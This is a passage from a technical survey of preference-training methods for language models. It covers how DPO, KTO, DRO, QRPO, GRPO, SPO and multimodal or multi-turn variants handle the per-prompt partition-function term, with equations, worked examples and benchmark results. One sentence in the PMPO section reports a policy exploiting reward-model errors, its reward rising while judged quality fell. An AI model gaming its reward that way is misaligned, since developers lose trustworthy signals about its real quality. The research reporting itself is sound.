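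The largest differences were on benchmarks. The table shows scores for Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, after one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
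| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO kept most of its lead when trained on only one response from each pair, half the data. Replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$, as in BCO and DPO, removes almost all of the lead (last row). So most of the gain here seems to come from the shape of KTO's loss, which gives little weight to extreme examples, rather than from dropping the pairs.

KTO also did better than DPO when people judged the answers. On 214 prompts, they preferred the answer from a Mistral-7B model trained with KTO to the one in the data set 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the gap was smaller (65.2% against 60.0%) and not statistically significant.

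These experiments don't test the constant-threshold objection. A response was labeled "good" if it had beaten another response to the same prompt, so easy prompts had no more good labels than hard ones. That is still true when KTO sees only one response from each pair. In another test, KTO matched or beat DPO on Llama-7B even after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples, but they discarded them at random, not mainly from hard prompts.

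Jung and colleagues found that KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic's dialogues. BCO's classifier with the reward shift beat DPO for StableLM-2-1.6B on those dialogues and for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

They then imitated user ratings by marking a response good only if it had the top helpfulness score, which some kinds of task received far more often than others. KTO failed to improve StableLM-2-1.6B in two of three such data sets, whereas BCO improved it in all three. On one of them, they compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

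| Version of BCO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt weights | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used PMPO to train Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each, and a reward model marked the top two good and the bottom two bad. Gemma learned from good responses alone and from bad ones alone, but it learned faster from both. PMPO was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst responses. Partway through training, GPT-4's ratings of the policy trained on both labels fell while its reward kept rising, a sign that it was exploiting errors in the reward model.

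PMPO's most striking result for bad examples comes from a robot that stacks objects. Each situation in the data had only one action, marked good or bad, so DPO could not have used the data. Imitating all the recorded actions earned a reward of 24. Adding the good labels raised it to 26, adding the bad labels raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The data contained many failures, which the bad labels taught the robot to avoid. But the labels again compared each response or action with what was normal in its own situation, so these tests don't show how well PMPO works with a common standard for all prompts.

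### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Writing code is a better test, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of how other attempts do, and hard problems produce more failures. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO and KTO on the same pool of generated programs. DPO needed a passing and a failing program for each pair, while KTO could also use unpaired programs. The results were nearly the same. KTO was ahead on five of seven scores, but no gap was larger than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

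The single threshold therefore did no visible harm, even though the labels depended on how hard each problem was, but being able to use unpaired programs helped little.

Researchers have since extended unpaired training to other uses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that don't write text strictly from left to right. *ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO to train assistants for phones and other devices to suggest queries. ToolRec's formula makes the single threshold explicit by defining the reference point as an average over the whole data set.

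*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) addresses a different problem with "bad" labels. When a model learns one user's tastes, the negative examples can also contain qualities that everyone wants, so training against them could make the model less helpful in general. The paper's method subtracts an estimate of this "positive bias" from the negative signal, and it consistently beat the methods it was compared with on several personalisation tasks.

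## Can the prompt term be learned or calculated instead of cancelled?

The prompt term can be learned or calculated. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to estimate it, and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that a short formula gives the term. Both can then train on one response at a time, but most methods of this kind still need several scored responses to each prompt at some stage.

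### Learning the term alongside the policy

Under the optimal policy, the reward of any response is its implicit reward plus the prompt term. Richemond and colleagues write the prompt term as $V(x)$ and train a value network to predict it while they train the policy. DRO's loss is the squared error in this equation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

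Each example is a prompt, a response and a number, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The responses can come from any source. $V(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, unlike KTO's threshold.

The loss is zero when the policy is RLHF's optimal policy and $V(x)$ is the true prompt term. This is the only optimum if the data cover exactly the responses that the reference model can give (Theorem 1 in the DRO paper). A loss of zero requires the policy to follow the formula for the optimal policy, with $e^{V(x)/\beta}$ in place of $Z(x)$. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so $e^{V(x)/\beta}$ must equal $Z(x)$, which leaves only one possible policy.

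For prompt A in the earlier example, the two answers' rewards give two equations, and the rule that probabilities add up to one gives a third. These are enough to find the three unknowns, the two implicit rewards and $V(A)=1.434$.

With only one rated response per prompt, there are too few equations to determine both the value and the policy. The value network could memorise each reward, so that $V(x)=r(x,y)$, while the policy stayed equal to the reference model. Every error would then be zero even though the policy had learned nothing. Theorem 1 rules this out only by assuming full coverage. On a real log of single ratings, DRO therefore depends on the value network estimating each prompt's level from similar prompts rather than memorising its reward.

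### What a wrong value does to the policy

Richemond and colleagues also work out how much harm an inaccurate $V$ can do. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the data's responses came, and let $\pi_V$ be the policy that minimises the loss when $V$ is fixed. Let $V^{\pi_V}(x)$ be the value that would fit this policy best, which is the average of $r-\hat r$ over the data's responses. Then

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\right)\right|$$

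The first factor on the right is the error in the value. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the source of the data, and it is zero if the responses come from the policy itself. A wrong value therefore does harm with old data but not with fresh samples from the policy.

Suppose DRO had to use a single value for prompts A and B, and the data contained all four answers equally often. With $\beta=1$, the best single value is about 3.45, while the true prompt terms are 1.434 for A and 4.620 for B. The policy would give A's better answer a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.88, and B's better answer 0.62 instead of 0.73. For prompt A, the bound on the error in a log-probability is 2.09. The actual error for A's worse answer is 1.98, so the bound is nearly tight here.

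### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two models from Google's older T5 family. They normalised the rewards over the whole data set, which preserved the differences between prompts. To get labels for KTO, they marked a response good if its reward was above its batch's average. PaLM 2, another Google model, judged the answers to five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

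| Comparison | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |

The labels in this test depended on how well each prompt had been answered in general, so KTO's single threshold may have hurt its results. But KTO received only good-or-bad labels, while DRO received the full scores, and that alone could explain DRO's lead. The lead was also smaller with the larger model.

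A second experiment isolates the prompt term better. With T5-Large and a shorter training run, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time when the value could vary within a batch and 72.1% when the whole batch shared one value. Head to head, the version with varying values won 54.9% of the time. The value network had to be separate from the policy, because sharing one network cut the win rate against the starting model to 55.5%.

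UltraFeedback has several responses to many of its prompts, so these results don't show how well DRO works when every prompt has only one response. The models were also small, and Richemond and colleagues say DRO needs testing on more tasks and larger models. QRPO's developers left DRO out of their comparisons, partly because it has no open implementation and partly because training two networks together loses much of DPO's simplicity.

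### Why not estimate Z by sampling?

The partition function is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. It seems that a developer could sample some responses, score them and take the average:

$$\hat Z(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate how noisy this is when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For large $n$, the standard deviation of the estimated prompt term is

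$$\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, estimating $Z$ with tolerable noise takes around $e^{100}$ samples. Matrenok and colleagues round this to $10^{40}$, although it is closer to $3\times10^{43}$. It takes so many because a response that is one standard deviation better counts 22,000 times as much in the average. Nearly all of $Z$ comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, and only about one sample in $10^{23}$ is that good.

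This estimate is more a worst case than a general law, because it assumes that rewards have no upper limit and a standard deviation of ten times $\beta$. If the standard deviation were only twice $\beta$, the same formula would give about $e^4$, or 55, samples.

Sampling is also much easier when answers are either right or wrong. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses sampling in its method, A\*-PO. A\*-PO first has the reference model answer every training prompt several times and estimates each prompt term from the scores. It then trains the policy with a squared loss like DRO's, on one new response per prompt.

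The estimate is biased, as the paper notes, because it takes the logarithm of a noisy average. The bias is worst on hard problems. With $\beta=0.1$ and rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time has a prompt term of 0.54. With eight samples, there is a 92% chance that all of them are wrong, in which case the estimate is 0.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) estimates the term from a group of responses generated by a slightly older copy of the policy, which also serves as the reference model. If two of eight answers are right, the estimate is 0.86 with $\beta=0.1$, 0.36 with $\beta=1$ and 0.26 with $\beta=10$. As $\beta$ grows, the estimate moves from the best reward in the group, 1, towards the average, 0.25.

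### Replacing rewards with ranks

QRPO avoids estimating $Z$ by choosing a reward for which it is already known. Matrenok and colleagues replace the reward of a response with its rank among the reference model's answers to the same prompt:

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big]$$

A response that scores at least as well as 90% of those answers has a rank of 0.9. If ties are rare, the ranks of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. A tenth of the answers are in the bottom tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. The average of $e^{q/\beta}$ is then a simple integral:

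$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so every prompt has the same partition function. With $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 and the prompt term is $0.1\log 2203$, or 0.77. QRPO puts this constant into DRO's squared loss in place of $V(x)$, with the rank as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

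The policy should therefore raise the probability of a response only if its rank is above 0.77:

| Rank | Target implicit reward | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.27 | × 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 0 | × 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | × 3.7 |
| 1.00 | 0.23 | × 10 |

Even an answer that is better than average loses probability if it is below the 77th percentile, because probabilities must sum to one and the best answers take a larger share. With $\beta=0.01$ only the top 5% of answers gain probability, and with $\beta=0.001$ only the top 1% do.

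This threshold predicts what happens to the responses in a preference data set. In one data set, the chosen responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. Training on it with $\beta=0.1$ made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. When $\beta$ was 0.01 or less, both became less likely, as often happens with DPO. Matrenok and colleagues nevertheless got their best chat results with a $\beta$ of 0.0003. They warn that such training improves a model quickly and can then damage it, because nothing in the data controls which other responses become more likely.

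### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, a method that learns from reward differences. They trained 225 models with each method and used the same reward model to score the responses for all four. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the best model from each method.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
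| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO did better than the other methods on Llama, and clearly better than DPO, but on Mistral it matched the best of them. Part of its advantage on Llama may come from using the scores themselves, while DPO and SimPO used only which response scored higher. However, REBEL also used the scores and did no better than DPO.

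The second task was solving LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. The starting model passed 20.9%. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%. The margins of error for QRPO and DPO are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so QRPO's lead over DPO is modest.

### What ranking removes

QRPO makes the prompt terms equal by discarding differences in reward level between prompts. This doesn't harm the policy, because the policy doesn't depend on that level, but it means QRPO can't use a judgement that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

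Ranking also discards the size of the gaps within a prompt, which the policy does depend on. In the two-prompt example, the better answer has a rank of 1 and the worse one a rank of 0.5 on both prompts, so QRPO would train the same preference on each, even though A's answers are 2 points apart and B's only 1. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that ranks may not suit every task. They show that one can apply a function $f$ to the ranks and still calculate $Z$, as the integral of $e^{f(t)/\beta}$. But $f$ is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the difference between A's gap and B's.

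For $Z$ to be constant, the scores must also have few ties. If answers are only right or wrong, many share the same rank, and $Z$ again depends on how often the reference model solves the problem. In such cases, QRPO estimates the share of answers with each score by counting.

A user's thumbs-up doesn't give a response's rank. To calculate the rank, a developer needs a scorer, usually a reward model, and several of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues used 1 to 20 answers per prompt. With $n$ answers, the standard error of a rank near the middle is $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 0.16 for ten answers.

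The best chat models needed only one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference answer, the estimated rank is 1 if the training response scores at least as well and 0 if it doesn't. In this setting, QRPO needs two responses to the same prompt to compare, just as DPO does. More reference answers helped mainly when the training responses came from the reference model itself. The responses in Magpie-Air came from a stronger model and mostly outranked the reference answers anyway.

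### Reward differences and group averages

*REBEL* (2024) keeps the cancellation but uses scores instead of labels. For two responses to the same prompt, it trains the difference between the implicit rewards to match the difference between the rewards:

$$\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big]^2$$

REBEL can therefore learn that A's answers are 2 points apart and B's are 1 point apart, but it still cancels the prompt term, so both responses must answer the same prompt.

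This loss is closely related to DRO's. Write $e$ for the reward minus the implicit reward. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws from the same source, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1-e_2)^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)=2\,\min_V\,\mathbb{E}\big[(e-V)^2\big]$$

The left side is REBEL's loss for a prompt, and the right side is four times DRO's loss with the best possible $V$. Cancelling the prompt term therefore leads to the same policy as learning it perfectly. In practice, the two differ because a value network, unlike subtraction, can carry information from one prompt to another.

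Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many developers use to train reasoning models, compares each response with a group average. The policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\frac1G\sum_j r_j}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, found that the share of GRPO's samples in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. These samples are wasted, as tied responses are in DPO.

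The group average estimates the policy's expected reward, which differs from the prompt term. GRPO can still use it because the responses come from the current policy. For such responses, subtracting any number that is fixed for the prompt leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its noise. The bound for DRO is consistent with this, since its second factor is zero when responses come from the current policy. GRPO therefore needs a baseline to reduce noise, but DRO learns from old data and needs the right value to avoid bias.

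### A learned Z that noise could replace

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) learns $Z(x)$ during reinforcement learning. A small three-layer network takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs an estimate of $\log Z(x)$. The loss is DRO's squared error in a slightly different form, with log-probabilities divided by response length. It is meant to train the policy to produce many kinds of good solution, in proportion to their rewards, instead of only one.

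On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with FlowRL averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO, an older method that trains a full value network. With 32 billion parameters, FlowRL averaged 48.4%, GRPO 38.3% and PPO 43.3%. FlowRL also did better on programming tasks.

However, FlowRL samples eight responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. This removes most of the difference in reward level between prompts before the network for $Z$ can learn it.

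Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether that network is useful by replacing its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The average score on the same benchmarks was 36.2%, slightly higher than with the learned $Z$. They argue that reinforcement learning lasts only a few hundred updates, too few for a new network to learn such a complicated quantity, so its output stays close to noise.

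Noise does so little damage for a simpler reason. FlowRL samples responses from a recent copy of the policy and reweights them to correct for the difference between that copy and the current policy. A number that doesn't depend on the response should therefore have almost no effect on the average update, whether it is accurate or random. The experiment doesn't show that DRO could do without its value network, because DRO trains on old responses and its results got worse when a whole batch shared one value.

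An inaccurate $Z$ can still make training unstable. In a FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's never exceeded 6.2. Liu and colleagues' own method, GFlowRL, drops the network and uses the group's average of $r-\hat r$, the value that best fits the current policy. It scored 40.9% on the benchmarks and trained a 235-billion-parameter model on which FlowRL failed to converge.

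Most of GFlowRL's gain seems to come from another change, which limits the influence of responses with extreme errors. Without that limit, the score was 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL's. GFlowRL makes the estimate of $Z$ more stable, but it still needs several responses to each prompt.

### A running value for each prompt

Xu and Ding's method, SPO, spreads the responses to a prompt over time. The policy writes one response per visit to a prompt, and SPO compares its reward with a record of how earlier attempts went. The record consists of a count of successes, $a$, and a count of failures, $b$. For a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, the update is

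$$a\leftarrow\rho\,a+r,\qquad b\leftarrow\rho\,b+(1-r),\qquad \hat v(x)=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The factor $\rho$, which is below 1, gives older results less weight, and their weight falls faster when the policy has changed a lot. Suppose $\rho=0.875$ and both counts are 4, so $\hat v$ is 0.5. A correct answer has an advantage of $1-0.5=0.5$, and $\hat v$ then rises to about 0.56. Because the advantage is calculated from $\hat v$ before it changes, a single response is enough for an update, and the policy can learn from it even if other recent attempts had the same result.

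Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. On five competitions, the most common of 32 answers was right 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO.

Speed may be the greater benefit. GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which takes a long time when a model uses tools over many steps. In a simulation, SPO collected 24 responses in 112 seconds, while a group-based method took 486 seconds. But SPO started 48 attempts and kept the first 24 to finish, which can favour short responses.

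SPO's value is a baseline, like GRPO's group average, not an estimate of the prompt term. It tracks the policy's expected reward, so SPO has to keep updating it as the policy changes. The prompt term depends only on the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, so A\*-PO's estimate of it shouldn't adapt as the policy improves, although Xu and Ding criticise A\*-PO for keeping it fixed.

*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refines the method for agents, which act over many steps. It records each result according to the version of the policy that produced it, and changes how SPO standardises the advantages so that long responses count for more in the average, as they do in the loss. On text-based household tasks, the average reward over the course of training rose from 0.53 to 0.72 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.24. In a shorter test, the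 new standardisation alone added 10.7 points, so much of the gain probably had little to do with better value estimates.

Both versions need prompts that recur. Xu and Ding also collected eight responses to each prompt before training to start the record, and Ruan and colleagues list this preparation as a limitation of their method. Most prompts in a chat log occur only once, so there would be no history to compare with.

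The value of a new prompt has to be estimated from other prompts, as in DRO. Ruan and colleagues cite several reinforcement learning methods that do this. One of them, $V_0$, uses a general value model that stays fixed during training. Before the policy has written anything, this model predicts whether the policy will succeed. A related method, $V_{0.5}$, combines that prediction with the results of a few attempts.

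## Does the same problem arise with images, rewritten instructions and multi-turn dialogue?

The same problem arises in all three cases, because the prompt in DPO's mathematics is everything the model sees before it responds. That can include an image, a list of formatting rules or the earlier turns of a conversation. If any of this differs between the chosen and rejected sides, the prompt terms differ too. Some designs avoid the problem by using each prompt equally often on both sides.

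### The same answer with a different image

Models that answer questions about images often describe things the image doesn't show, an error called hallucination. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary DPO does little to make a model use the image. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model of this kind, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. Both versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a hallucination benchmark. The model had apparently learned which answers sound better regardless of the image.

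Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. The response $y$ to question $x$ should have a higher implicit reward with the original image $m$ than with an altered image $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y)-\hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

Wang and colleagues made the altered image by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original. They trained on this loss, DPO's loss and an "anchor" term, which pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above zero so that the response doesn't become less probable.

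Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 42% with mDPO, compared with 56% with DPO. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it was 54% with mDPO and 65% with DPO. On another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in the images with mDPO (67.4%) than with DPO (74.1%), so part of the improvement may come from saying less.

### What the image loss leaves out

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, put the full reward into the Bradley-Terry model and showed that two partition functions remain. With $u$ for the difference between the implicit rewards, the correct margin is $u+c$, where

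$$c=\beta\log Z(m,x)-\beta\log Z(m',x)$$

Leaving out $c$ changes only the pair's weight in the gradient, as in any cross-prompt comparison. The weight should be $\sigma(-(u+c))$ but is $\sigma(-u)$. This is too high if the reference model's answers are better overall with the original image, and too low if they are better with the altered one.

Suppose the question is "What animal is this?", the original image is a photo of a cat and the altered image is completely black. The only possible answers are "cat" and "dog", the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. With the photo, "cat" has a reward of 2 and "dog" has a reward of 0. With the black image, both have a reward of 0. The optimal policy answers "cat" 88% of the time for the photo and 50% of the time for the black image. For this policy, $u$ is 0.57 and $c$ is 1.43, so the weight should be 0.12 but is 0.36.

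As with prompts A and B earlier, the policy could fit the reward difference of 2 without $c$ only by giving worse answers. It could say "cat" for the black image at most 14% of the time and would have to say "dog" otherwise. A real model could instead move the probability to "The image is blank", which would be an improvement, but the loss doesn't control which answers gain probability.

Adding $c$ would not fully solve the problem. Nobody collects labels for these pairs, and the original image is always assumed to win, so the loss keeps widening the gap even after it reaches 2.

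### Swapping the responses

Liu and colleagues' remedy, SymMPO, gives the second image its own good response. They pair each image $m$ with the most similar other image in the data set, $m'$, and generate a good response to each, $y$ and $y'$. The policy then learns to prefer $y$ to $y'$ for $m$, and $y'$ to $y$ for $m'$. Each comparison uses one image and one question, so its prompt terms cancel. Another loss term keeps the two margins similar. SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO and the anchor.

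They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-question pairs:

| Benchmark | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 40.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| MMStar, overall score | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Object-HalBench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

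SymMPO beat mDPO on all five, but mDPO had already achieved most of the gain over DPO on AMBER, despite its missing term. SymMPO's lead on MMHal-Bench is seven answers out of 96. Removing the swapped-response loss from SymMPO lowered its AMBER accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing the anchor lowered it by 3.1. Both newer methods did worse than DPO on Object-HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that their training data caused this, because the captions they used to check responses left out fine details.

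*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) tests the missing term more directly by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that holds the response fixed and changes the image. The image version scored 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO when a model generated the second image from scratch, and 0.56 points lower when an editing program changed one detail of the original. This fits the theory, since nearly identical images should have similar prompt terms. But changing what the model compares also changes what it learns, so the missing term may not explain the whole difference.

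The paper's own method, IC-VCO, shows the model both images at once and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Both responses then have the same prompt. These are the average scores on five benchmarks with the edited images:

| Method | Do all prompt terms cancel? | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | No | 62.02 | 66.24 |
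| SymMPO, without its ordinary DPO term | Yes | 62.11 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | Yes | 63.35 | 66.82 |

mDPO and SymMPO are practically level here. IC-VCO did best, but it has other additions too, and without its anchor its score on the first model fell to 61.15.

### A balancing rule

Prompt terms can also cancel in comparisons that involve several prompts. Suppose a label says that one group of answers, $W$, is better than another, $L$, and that a group's value is the sum of its rewards. Let $n_W(x)$ and $n_L(x)$ be the number of answers to prompt $x$ in each group. Then

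$$\sum_W r-\sum_L r=\sum_W\hat r-\sum_L\hat r+\beta\sum_x\big[n_W(x)-n_L(x)\big]\log Z(x)$$

The last sum is zero, whatever the partition functions are, if each prompt appears equally often in both groups. An ordinary DPO pair is the smallest case, with one prompt that appears once in each group.

In the earlier example, prompt A's answers have rewards of 2 and 0, and prompt B's have 5 and 4. If the first group contains A's better answer and B's worse one, and the second contains the other two, the groups' rewards add up to 6 and 5. Their implicit rewards add up to −0.05 and −1.05, so the difference between the groups is 1 for both kinds of reward.

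### Matched and swapped instructions

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a comparison of this kind to teach models to follow detailed instructions. It starts with an instruction $x_1$ and a response $y_1$ that satisfies it. A language model then adds, removes or revises some of the requirements to produce $x_2$, which $y_1$ no longer satisfies, and writes a suitable response $y_2$. For example, $x_1$ might ask for five career ideas and $x_2$ for three.

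The matched group is $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, and the swapped group is $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$. Each instruction appears once in each group, so the rule holds. Zhang and colleagues write the loss as a mixture of "output" preferences, which compare responses, and "input" preferences, which compare instructions. The terms combine into

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}}=-\log\sigma(s_1+s_2),\qquad \begin{aligned}s_1&=\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_1,y_2)\\ s_2&=\hat r(x_2,y_2)-\hat r(x_2,y_1)\end{aligned}$$

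Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are ordinary within-prompt margins. DPO would apply the logistic function to each separately, while IOPO applies it to their sum. If the two comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model independently, $\sigma(s_1+s_2)$ is the probability that the matched response wins in both comparisons, given that it wins in both or in neither.

Because both pairs share one function, they also share one weight. If $s_1$ is 4 and $s_2$ is −1, the policy ranks the responses to $x_2$ wrongly. DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.73, but IOPO gives both pairs 0.05.

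IOPO nevertheless outperformed DPO. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, Qwen2-7B scored 59.9% with IOPO and 52.7% with DPO, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.2% with IOPO and 71.5% with DPO. The gains on most other measures were between 1 and 3 points. DPO had trained on different rejected responses, so Zhang and colleagues also trained it on IOPO's pairs, and it still scored lower. They credit the input preferences, but both methods had the same two margins for each example in that comparison, so the advantage must come from adding the margins together or from details of training.

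### Why breaking the rule often costs little

Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper loss that breaks the rule. It uses

$$2\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_1,y_2)-\hat r(x_2,y_1)$$

Here $x_1$ appears twice on the winning side and once on the losing side, while $x_2$ appears only on the losing side, so the term $\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$ is missing. On average, this version did 0.48% worse than full IOPO and 2.03% better than DPO.

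In another test, they compared training on pairs with one response and two instructions, which also leaves out a prompt term, with training on pairs with one instruction and two responses, which doesn't. Averaged over eight scores, the models trained on the two-instruction pairs did 0.6 points worse for Qwen2-7B and 0.1 points better for Llama-3.1-8B.

The small differences make sense if both kinds of training use all four combinations of instruction and response. The two margins add up to $s_1+s_2$ whether one fixes the instructions or the responses, so the linear part of the loss is identical. As with RPO, the missing terms affect only the pull toward zero. This does not hold for mDPO, because it lowers the probability of a response to the altered image without raising the probability of a better response to that image.

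### What a balanced comparison can't recover

A balanced comparison, like a pair of responses to the same prompt, can't reveal a prompt's level. A single judgement that an answer to prompt A beats an answer to prompt B is unbalanced, and rearranging that one label can't make it balanced.

A balanced comparison of two prompts also measures only the sum of their margins. A sum of 4 could come from margins of 2 and 2, or 5 and −1. The model has to separate the two margins using other examples.

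### Conversations that drift apart

In a conversation, the prompt for each turn is the whole history up to that point. Suppose two agents get the same shopping request. One searches for "red shirt" and the other for "shirt", so they see different results and their next actions respond to different prompts. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains assistants that call software tools, allows the chosen and rejected dialogues to differ in their states and number of turns.

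The prompt terms can still cancel. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the history as a state $s_t$ and the model's next output as an action $a_t$. Each state has a value $V(s_t)$, which plays the role of the prompt term but takes account of everything that can follow. If an action always leads to the same next state, then

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\hat r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

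When the rewards are summed over turns, the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value is zero once the task has ended, so the total reward is the sum of the implicit rewards plus $V(s_0)$. Two trajectories from the same starting state share $V(s_0)$, so it cancels in the difference between their total rewards, even if the trajectories have different lengths.

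This justifies using DPO on whole trajectories, provided the program adds up only the probabilities of the model's own outputs. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) does this by leaving text from the environment out of the loss. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) likewise defines one partition function over all trajectories for a query, but describes the resulting feedback as coarse.

The cancellation fails if the environment is random. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) identifies a leftover term that depends on this randomness and notes that its multi-turn loss is valid only when this term is zero. At each turn, the term is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states it could have reached. It is zero for a calculator, which always returns the same answer, but may not be for a person, whose answers can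 vary. Suppose asking a customer the same question leads to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0, with equal probability. Two attempts can then differ by 4 points through luck alone, and DPO will attribute the difference to the agent's actions.

### DMPO changes the objective

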